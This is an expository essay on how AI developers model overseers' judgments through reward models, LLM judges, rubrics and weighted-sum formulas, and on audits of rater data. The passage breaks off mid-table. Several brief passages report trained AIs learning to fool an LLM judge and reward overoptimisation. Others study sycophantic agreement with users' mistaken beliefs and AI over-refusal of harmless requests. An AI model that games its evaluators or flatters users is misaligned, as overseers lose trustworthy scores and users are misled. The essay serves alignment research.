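More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would have occurred even if they had followed a fixed rule, because 60 choices are too few to fit a model precisely. Boerstler and colleagues take the rest as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But people might instead keep the same weights and answer close calls inconsistently, which would also make the models fitted to each session differ. This explanation fits the findings that answers were less stable when the fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, and that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

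The small gap between the table's rows probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each model in the second row had up to ten times as much data as the models in the first, which made it more precise.

Close calls are the most useful cases for estimating how someone trades one feature against another, but the answers to them are also the least reliable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that this can cause trouble for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next question to be as informative as possible. The algorithm may keep asking an overseer about the cases they answer most erratically. Repeating some of those questions on another day would at least show the developer how much the answers vary.

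### Wanting one thing and doing another

Suppose a developer has solved all these problems and can predict an overseer's rating of any possible report. Suppose also that the overseer takes off points when agents admit to problems. The overseer may want careful work and wrongly believe that careful agents have nothing to admit, in which case the developer should correct the ratings. Or the overseer may want reports that will please a customer and be judging them correctly, in which case the developer should leave the ratings alone or find another overseer, but the captured policy is identical in both cases.

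Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher who reviewed judgmental bootstrapping.) They model a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

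For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Observed behaviour therefore rules out no values, even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They show that if an AI acted on the wrong reward function, the resulting loss could be at least half the worst possible loss.

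The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Unfortunately, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and values doing anything else.
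- The person values nothing and just happens to behave this way.

Running the program for the true explanation produces the person's policy, and a few more lines can declare that the person values following that policy. So the first absurd explanation can't be much longer than the true one. It will probably be shorter, because a realistic account of a person has to specify when each bias operates and how strong it is. Simplicity also can't distinguish an overseer who wants careful work and is fairly good at recognising it from one who wants careless work and is equally bad at recognising it. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

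In practice people usually agree that someone who orders soup and spills it did not want to spill it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone. They think someone who starts with a few of them might be able to infer the rest from data.

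A developer can reasonably assume that overseers mean what they say after seeing the evidence. The developer could show the overseer the audit results, in which agents that admitted problems had done better work, and ask whether the ratings should change. The overseer's answer is only more behaviour, so it proves nothing by itself, but combined with the assumption it is good evidence about whether the penalty for admitting problems was a mistake.

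### Tests that can separate rival models

Inferring an overseer's values may require an assumption, but experiments can often test how the overseer uses the cues. Rival models tend to agree on typical cases, so the researcher should look for cases where they disagree.

One way to test whether an overseer reasons as the fitted weights suggest is to compare reports whose cues conflict. The overseer in the three-cue example had a captured policy of 30 + 5E − 4P + 2L, where E is the number of supported claims, P is the number of admitted problems and L is the length in pages. Under a rival model, this overseer prefers the report with more supported claims and uses the other cues only to break ties. The two models usually predict the same choice. Suppose, however, that both reports are six pages long, and one has seven supported claims and no admitted problems, while the other has eight supported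 claims and four problems. The captured policy gives them scores of 77 and 66, so it predicts that the overseer will prefer the first report, while the rival model predicts the second. If the ratings contain random error with a standard deviation of 13 points, as in the earlier example, an overseer who follows the captured policy will prefer the first report only about three quarters of the time, so the researcher needs several such pairs.

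Another way is to change one cue and leave everything else alone. Suppose the question is whether each admitted problem costs 4 points or whether admitting any problems costs 8 points, however many there are. These are the predictions for a six-page report with eight supported claims:

| Admitted problems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points for each problem | 82 | 78 | 74 | 70 | 62 |
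| 8 points for any problems | 82 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |

If reports seldom admit more than three problems, the formulas rarely differ by more than 4 points on ordinary work and would be hard to tell apart using a sample of real ratings. The researcher could instead prepare two versions of the same report, one admitting one problem and the other three, and have the overseer rate them some weeks apart. The first formula predicts a drop of 8 points and the second predicts none. With random error of 13 points in each rating, the researcher would need about 21 reports, each rated in both versions, for a difference of 8 points to reach two standard errors.

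The test needs far fewer reports if it goes outside the usual range. The first formula predicts a drop of 16 points between one problem and five, so about six reports would be enough. Going outside the range also tests the formula where it is most likely to fail, which matters if agents trained against it start writing reports unlike any in the original sample. But an overseer may abandon their usual method when a report is strange, so it is safer to use both moderate and extreme versions.

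Adding and removing cues can also show whether an overseer sums the cues or averages them. Birnbaum (1976) used a design of this kind, training people to predict a number from each of two cues separately and then asking them to predict it from one cue or from both. A mildly favourable fact always raises the rating if the overseer sums, but it can lower the rating of an excellent report if the overseer averages. Removing a cue would have exposed the misleading weight on padding files, since hiding the padding from the overseer would not have changed the ratings.

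Ratings alone cannot show the order in which an overseer looks at the cues. To find that out, the researcher can hide each part of the report behind a button and record which parts the overseer opens, and in what order. If an overseer regularly rejects reports after opening only the list of admitted problems, a weighted sum of all three cues poorly describes how that overseer judges, even if it predicts the rejections well.

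## Where does AI training already rely on a model of its overseers?

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, already train them using models of human judgment. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the AI's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the AI to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), RLHF and a variant in which another AI supplies the feedback are together still the main way to train LLMs on work that a program can't check.

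A reward model is a captured policy, since developers fit it to people's judgments and then use it in their place. It is much less explicit than Hoffman's formulas because it is usually a neural network with billions of parameters, and nobody can read the overseers' policy from those parameters. Developers have also built more explicit models, ranging from lists of principles to weighted sums similar to Hoffman's.

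### Reward models

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported an early success. People without special expertise watched pairs of short clips of an AI playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the better clip in each pair. They had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did, and could teach it some new behaviours in about an hour.

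To turn such choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. According to *B-Pref* (2021), Christiano and colleagues also used this formula, and calculated a clip's score by adding up the predicted rewards for each moment in it.

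Training adjusts the network to reduce its average loss. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With the random error assumed in the three-cue example, the overseer prefers report A to report B about 78% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model predicts this rate when it scores A 1.25 points above B. Its loss is then .25 when the overseer chooses A and 1.50 when the overseer chooses B, and over many such choices this lead gives the lowest average loss. The model's estimate of how much better A seems to the overseer therefore depends on how consistently the overseer chooses A.

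Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank answers without indicating whether the best one is good enough. Some developers instead fit reward models to ratings by regression, as Hoffman did. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the two approaches and got its best results by combining them.

The network reads the whole question and answer rather than a list of cues, and a final layer converts its internal representation into one number. Reading the full text removes one of the main weaknesses of a captured policy, because the network could in principle learn to notice a copied test log that no researcher had thought to record. It could also learn to reward length or confident language, and no one could tell from the score.

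The developer can then use the score to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, or to train the AI. In training, the AI writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the AI's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike Goldberg's patients, who did not change their test profiles to suit a formula, an AI in training changes its answers to suit the reward model, which can lead to overoptimisation.

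### Predicting what an overseer would approve

Paul Christiano had earlier proposed a more general use for a model of an overseer, as an alternative to building AI agents that pursue goals. His "approval-directed agent" estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after perhaps a few hours of thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. To train the agent, the developer asks the overseer to rate a random sample of proposed actions and fits a model to the ratings.

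Christiano argued that mistakes would do less damage with an approval-directed agent. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work, which the overseer can notice and correct, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might have a reason to hide the problem. The drawback is that an approval-directed agent acts only on ideas that look good to its overseer. In chess, for example, it plays the moves that the overseer thinks are good.

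The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake, as one of Christiano's examples shows. An agent can drive over a bridge or take a slightly longer road. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it expects the overseer to know whether the bridge will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of .99 and the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead give .995 to the longer road, 1 to a safe crossing and 0 to a collapse, the agent takes the longer road.

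Comparisons have the same problem. Overseers who know the condition of each bridge will prefer crossing to taking the longer road 99 times out of 100. A Bradley–Terry model that can't distinguish safe bridges from dangerous ones will therefore score crossing 4.6 points above the longer road, although crossing saves only a few minutes and is occasionally fatal.

### LLM judges

Instead of collecting thousands of comparisons, a developer can ask an existing LLM to grade the answers. Such an LLM judge weighs its instructions implicitly, even if the instructions themselves are explicit. If it works only from a prompt, its preferences come from its training text and whatever feedback its own developer used, so it isn't a model of any particular overseer.

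Developers can tune a judge to match a particular set of judgments. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a large LLM replaced the human overseers, so that the same "gold-standard" judge could provide the training data and evaluate the results. It rated answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on about 164,000 examples. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the large LLM's written reasoning, then received a reward of 1 − (error)²/81 for each score they gave. This reward penalises the square of the error, as Hoffman's regressions do.

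Tuning greatly improved the judges' agreement with the large LLM and left only a small difference between those that reasoned and those that didn't. The researchers then used the judges to train other AIs. The large LLM's scores for the AIs trained with non-reasoning judges eventually fell, while its scores for those trained with reasoning judges became very high, partly because these AIs learned to fool it. The judges' agreement with the large LLM on a fixed set of answers had not predicted these results.

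Tests of ordinary reward models suggest the same thing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to be useful in RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the leading reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench, a standard test of accuracy, correlated with worse results in RLHF.

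### Principles inferred from choices

In Constitutional AI, an LLM judges answers by the principles in a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's choices to a constitution that would explain them:

1. An LLM reads a pair of answers and the person's choice, and suggests principles behind it, such as preferring the more polite answer. It does this for every pair.
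2. An algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group.
4. An LLM applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and records which answer it favours, or that it isn't relevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps those whose correct predictions most outnumber their wrong ones.

An LLM judge can then use the constitution to predict new choices. The researchers tested this by inferring constitutions from 65 choices and predicting 65 others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did about as well with a constitution as without one, but this is weak evidence against the constitutions because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices and repeated the test. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the choices without a constitution and 66% with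 one inferred from the reversed data, so the constitutions contained information about the choices.

Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotators may not have used these principles, and that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, just as different sets of regression weights can. Some constitutions favoured wordy answers, for instance, though the annotators probably didn't do so on purpose. The researchers also accept that an ordinary reward model may be the better choice when accuracy matters most and there is enough data to train it.

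A constitution of this kind doesn't assign weights to its principles, so when two principles favour different answers, the LLM decides which matters more.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can make those weights explicit. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an LLM uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1, .7, .3 and .9. Another LLM decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. If a rubric has two essential criteria, one important one and one optional one, an answer that misses only the important one gets 2.3/3.0, or .77.

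Nobody fitted these weights to anyone's judgments, so the formula is a stated rule rather than a model of how a person judges. It was somewhat less accurate than having the LLM read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10, but because it is an explicit sum, people can check its score one item at a time.

Having a rubric clearly helped. A small LLM trained with the single-score version scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a test made up of medical conversations, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it had only the reference answer. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, about the same as with the LLM's rubrics. HealthBench itself uses rubrics to grade answers, so it may favour this kind of training.

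Developers now use rubrics even where a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the answer is right. In one study it covers, combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

### A weighted sum, step by step

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) fitted a weighted sum to people's choices. Its main dataset was pairs of answers from an AI assistant, in which people had picked the more helpful answer.

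The researchers first chose 13 qualities that might matter, such as factuality, readability and having enough detail. They had an LLM rate every answer from 1 to 10 on each quality. Higher scores should be better on every scale, so a 10 for bias means no bias. They then added the answer's length as a 14th cue and standardised all 14.

For each pair, they then subtracted one answer's cue values from the other's and used logistic regression to predict the person's choice from the differences. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with R as a weighted sum of the cue values. They penalised large weights to reduce overfitting and chose the penalty's strength by testing on parts of the data left out of the fitting.

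One of their examples is a question about what people can create with the programming language Java. The first answer says that Java is for creating computer applications, and the second just says "Robots." These are the standardised values of five of the cues, and what each contributes to the first answer's lead:

| Cue | First answer | Second answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
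| Helpfulness | 1.21 | .51 | .246 | .17 |
| Enough detail | .91 | −.08 | .235 | .23 |
| Factuality | 1.69 | −.57 | .187 | .42 |
| Readability | .56 | .56 | .184 | .00 |
| Attention to context | 2.12 | −.24 | .043 | .10 |

If the other nine cues were equal, the first answer would lead by .93, and the formula would predict a 72% chance that a person prefers it. Anyone can see from the table that factuality contributed the most.

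The weights are less informative about the raters than they look, because they depend on which LLM rates the qualities. Go and colleagues repeated the process with a smaller LLM, Flan-T5. The human choices were the same, but the weight on helpfulness fell from .246 to .037, the weight on attention to context rose from .043 to .420, and the weight on readability changed from .184 to −.120. They describe the order of the weights as generally consistent apart from a few qualities, but the two rankings of all 14 correlate at only .27. Many of the qualities overlap, which makes their separate weights unstable, and the two LLMs' ratings of "helpful" may also measure different things.

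### Compared with a regression from 1960

| | Hoffman's study of intelligence ratings | Go and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | 9 | 14 |
| Who supplies the cue values | The researcher, from existing records | An LLM, plus a count of length |
| What the judges see | Only the cue values | The full text of both answers |
| Judgments used for fitting | Ratings of 100 people | Choices between 10,000 pairs of answers |
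| Whose policy it is | One judge's | A pool of raters' |
| Method | Least-squares regression | Logistic regression with a penalty |

The number of cues has hardly changed. The biggest difference is that Hoffman's cues were facts about a person, from which the judge formed an opinion, whereas "helpfulness" is already an overall opinion of the answer. An LLM makes much of the judgment before the explicit formula is applied, in a way that the formula's weights don't show.

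An LLM that supplies the cues also solves a practical problem, since nobody has to read every report to fill in the cue values.

Pooling raters means that the weights may not describe anyone. Opposite preferences about length, for instance, would cancel out.

### Do explicit models lose accuracy?

Go and colleagues had several models pick the best of 16 answers to each question. Claude 2, another LLM, compared each pick with a random answer from the same 16. It preferred the weighted sum's pick 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 had rated the cues and 74% when Flan-T5 had. The figure was 59% for an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 and trained on the same choices, and 83% for a reward model trained on a larger collection of data.

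So the explicit model was better when data were scarce, and about equal to an ordinary reward model with far more data, though no people judged the results. Most of the gain came from using what an LLM had already learned about good answers, rather than from the weighted sum. Asking Flan-T5 only how helpful each answer was gave 71%, and the other 13 cues added about 3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

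*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM invent the cues too, by proposing criteria for a task. It adds existing measures from a library of 48, then uses regression to select the best cues and weight them from fewer than 100 human ratings. Ordinary regression would overfit with so few ratings, so *AutoMetrics* uses a form of partial least squares that makes each standardised cue's weight proportional to its own correlation with the ratings.

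This changes what the weights mean. In the earlier example of an overseer who ignores padding files, ordinary regression gave padding a weight of −.566. The new method would give it zero, which describes the overseer better. However, the predictions would correlate with the ratings at .40 instead of .57, because the formula would no longer subtract the padding from the total number of files.

Ryan and colleagues compared these weighted sums with an LLM judge given the human raters' original instructions, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure agreement with people on five tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the weighted sum agreed better on all five, by margins from .01 for chatbot answers to .12 for code suggestions. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it agreed better on four tasks but failed on travel plans (−.03, against .20 for the judge), which had only 72 examples in total.

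In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that fixed weights for combining ratings are too rigid, since safety matters a lot for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, is trained on ratings by people and LLMs to predict 19 separate ratings of an answer, such as correctness, safety and code readability. A small network then reads the question and chooses the weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the ratings favoured long answers, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one to remove its correlation with verbosity.

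ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying network. It did much better on reasoning and difficult conversations, and slightly worse on easy ones. Some of the gain may have come from the additional training data rather than the explicit structure. Naming the 19 ratings explains only the last step, because a large network still computes them. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how preferences between two answers form across the layers of such networks, and found that the process varied much more from pair to pair in ArmoRM than in a reward model with a single score.

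### Weights from a written policy

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards use a weighted sum but don't model how any particular rater judges. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted an LLM to refuse dangerous requests briefly and without lecturing, but to answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Human raters' preferences did not always fit the behaviour they wanted. For example, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere.

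The researchers broke the desired behaviour down into simple statements, such as that the answer contains an apology or criticises the user. An LLM estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities and a few broader categories built from them gave 18 to 23 cues, depending on the kind of request. For each request, the researchers generated four answers and ranked them according to the written policy. They then fitted a weight for each cue so that the better answer in each pair would score at least one point higher, and added the weighted sum of the cues to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

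This is closer to Ward's policy specifying, in which judges write a formula and adjust it, than to policy capturing. People labelled only 518 answers, to check and improve the LLM's estimates of the cues. The quality of those estimates depended heavily on the LLM, with the largest judging about 94% of the statements correctly and the next largest only 75%.

In a blind evaluation by the researchers, they compared an LLM trained with these rules with one trained on raters' judgments:

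| | Trained with rules | Trained on raters' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without disallowed content | 97.3% | 100% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 97.0% | 84.7% |
| Combined score (F1) | 97.1 | 91.7 |

The combined score weights the two goals equally, so a developer who worries mainly about disallowed content might still prefer the second LLM. Its excessive refusals may also be due more to the sample of judgments than to the raters. An earlier version refused every harmless request in the test because the data included too few cases of raters marking down an unnecessary refusal. With explicit rules, the researchers could fix such a problem by changing a rule or adding examples, without asking raters to start again.

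### How often do the models agree with people?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. *MindTailor* (2026) cites figures from a 2023 study in which two people agreed on about 63% of comparisons, counting ties, and on 81% of those where neither called a tie.

More recent studies report how much people agree with each other as well as how much an LLM judge agrees with people. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work, spending over an hour on each comparison. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people checked whether chatbot responses contained a particular violation. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked professional work against objective criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct.

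| | Two people | LLM judge and a person |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | 71% | 66% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The judge looks nearly as good as a person in all three. But on MKA's objective criteria, it disagreed with a person 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% between two people.

A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, just as Hoffman's formula agreed with one judge better than that judge agreed with themselves. Suppose all of GDPval's comparisons are equally difficult, there are no ties, and experts make independent errors. Experts who agree with each other 71% of the time must then each pick the more popular answer about 82% of the time (.824² + .176² = .71), so a model that always picked that answer would agree with each expert about 82% of the time. If the experts are instead unanimous on about 42% of the comparisons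 and evenly split on the rest, no model can do better than 71%. The AI judge's 66% agreement with experts could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

Comparing judges with a majority vote can make people look better than they are, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. In *R^3* (2026), which trains robots to reason in words, three AI judges matched the majority of three people on 90, 91 and 93 of 100 cases. Individual people matched it on an average of 94.7. If every case had a majority, two people agreed on an average of only about 89.

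*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree, comparing AI judges with the raters' pooled labels often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people. Pooling removes some of the raters' random error, so a judge compared with the pooled label has an easier target than a person compared with one other person.

Some disagreements matter less than others. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and the other had picked a side. When both picked a side, their average agreement was .68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The researchers had left out a sixth person who agreed less with the others.)

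AI judges tend to match human ratings least well where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found this for both reward models and LLM judges on open-ended questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same judges and people rated the same answers on several scales. For the quality of the work, the correlation between judges and people was .42, or 88% of the correlation between people. On two more subjective scales, it was 58% and 66% of the correlation between people. Judges can also differ from people when people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human raters agreed on about a quarter of the responses. On those responses, an LLM judge matched 93% of yes-or-no judgments but gave the same rating only 63% of the time on a scale with several points.

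How well an LLM judge agrees with humans can depend more on which humans are chosen than on which judge is used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by two groups of people. The judge's scores correlated at .43 to .61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only .03 to .07 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

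## What have models of AI raters revealed, and what if raters disagree?

A model of a rater can be useful even if nobody trains an AI on it. Developers collect thousands of raters' choices between AI answers to train reward models. A researcher can fit an explicit formula to the same choices to find out what the raters reward, much as Wallace did with the corn judges.

### Do raters reward agreement?

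Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) carried out an influential early audit in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They use "sycophancy" to mean an AI seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and closeness to the user's views. Each feature was scored 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these scores.

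The explicit formula predicted 71.3% of choices outside the fitting sample. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was only slightly more accurate, at about 72%.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that was better on one feature with an effect this large (a weight of .24) would win 56% of the time, but the weights add up, so an answer that was better on four such features would win about 72% of the time. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive when the researchers dropped part of the data or removed a feature. Truthfulness also had a positive weight.

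The crowdworkers may not have wanted agreement for its own sake. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed people a user's misconception with two replies, one correcting it and one endorsing it persuasively. People tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were judging replies to someone else and weren't allowed to look anything up, so at least some probably chose the wrong reply because they believed it.

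Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but under-represented factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers also generated answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. If an audit uses people's error marks as cues, its formula could therefore show a heavy weight on accuracy while confident mistakes go unmarked. Raters who overlook mistakes need time and a way to check facts, while those who notice mistakes but don't mind them need different instructions.

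Agreeing with the user is also often right, so a rater who wants correct answers will often pick the one that agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an LLM grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for HH-RLHF, for Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the users of a public website, and for Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries.

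| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preference for agreement was much weaker when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter than when the user was right about a fact, while Chatbot Arena's voters showed the opposite pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. Their raw comparisons don't hold other features constant as a regression does, so some of the large gap in Chatbot Arena could come from the responses' warmth or length.

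### Letting the data suggest the cues

A researcher who lists the features in advance can find only what they thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm propose the features:

1. A language model converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's.
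2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair.
3. An LLM looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. The researchers discard descriptions that fail to predict the feature in other pairs.
4. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates its effect on people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

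They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, formulas built from these features improved on chance by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model did. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses the same approach, found that 5 to 10 concepts, about as many as the cues Hoffman gave his judges, accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets.

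These are some of the effects that Movva and colleagues report:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% | 9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
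| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12% | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |

The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF wanted the AI to refuse dangerous requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters penalised refusals more than anything else. Developers often train a model on a mixture of such datasets, which may then contain conflicting preferences about the same behaviour.

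The penalty for uncertainty resembles how the overseer in the three-cue example marks agents down for admitting problems. But the feature covers both honest doubt and evasion, and raters may object only to the evasion.

An audit can also show which preferences a dataset can't measure. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, raters' choices can't reveal a preference about formality. Movva and colleagues found that the answers in PRISM, which come from 21 different LLMs, differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The answers in Community Alignment differ more in content, and come from a single LLM prompted to give answers that reflect diverse values. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to rate them.

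Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook factual errors. An audit of this kind is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning probably don't record whether it is correct.

### When a cue takes another cue's weight

The 34% penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment apparently reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant content rather than hostility to environmentalism. Movva and colleagues read the answers and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A separate feature for direct, on-topic answers raised the win rate by 36%, but the regression for sustainability controlled only for length, so its estimate could still include a penalty for straying off topic. A reward model trained on the same choices could learn to mark down sustainability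 even when a user asks about it.

Errors in measuring the cues can have the same effect. Suppose a rater cares only about truth. Each pair contains one true and one false answer, and the user agrees with the true one in 80% of pairs and the false one in the rest. An LLM labels which answer is true, and it is also right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the user's. The LLM's label and agreement with the user each match the rater's choice in 80% of pairs, and logistic regression gives them the same weight (ln 4, or 1.39). The rater therefore appears to value agreement as much as truth, despite caring only about truth.

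Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and argued that the remaining errors weren't a serious problem because the dataset was so large. More data would make the weights in this example more precise, but wouldn't bring them closer to the rater's real policy. The researchers also found it hard to separate the effect of agreeing with what users had said from the effect of agreeing with what they had implied, so they reported the two combined.

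Some of Community Alignment's annotators wrote down why they preferred an answer, which offers a partial check. In 60% of 5,000 pairs, an LLM judged that the explanation matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. A more direct test would be to add a relevant paragraph on sustainability to an answer, change nothing else, and see whether raters still object.

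### Correcting a weight

A developer who knows about a weight can show it to the overseers. Community Alignment's annotators would probably say they have nothing against sustainability, and the developer could then collect comparisons where sustainability is relevant. For agreement with users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often users are right in the data and giving more weight to cases where the AI should correct them.

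Movva and colleagues found Chatbot Arena votes that favoured an answer complying with a harmful request over one refusing it. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its performance in other areas stayed within the margin of error. The same correction also changed Chatbot Arena's ranking of AI models, shifting the ratings of 16 of 30 by at least 50 points.

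Nobody asked the voters whether they would accept the change. Someone who requests explicit content and votes against a refusal presumably wanted the content. Reversing that vote may well be justified, but it replaces the voter's policy with the developer's rather than correcting something the voter would consider a mistake.

A developer could also change the reward model instead of the data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with interpretable features, sorted by whether they agree or conflict with human preferences. One feature, for example, responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. Changing a feature's weight would be quicker than relabelling data, but an LLM writes each feature's description from a sample of texts, so the description may omit some of what the feature responds to.

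### One formula for people who disagree

These audits mostly treat a group of raters as a single judge, as reward models usually do. Suppose one overseer scores answers by E + 2L and another by E − 2L, where E is evidence and L is length, both standardised and uncorrelated. A formula fitted to all their ratings together is E, which leaves out length even though length affects both overseers' scores more than evidence does.

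With unequal numbers the formula is no better. If three overseers like long answers and two like short ones, the pooled formula is E + .4L. Here are three answers they might see:

| Answer | E | L | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | Pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long) | 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 1.8 |
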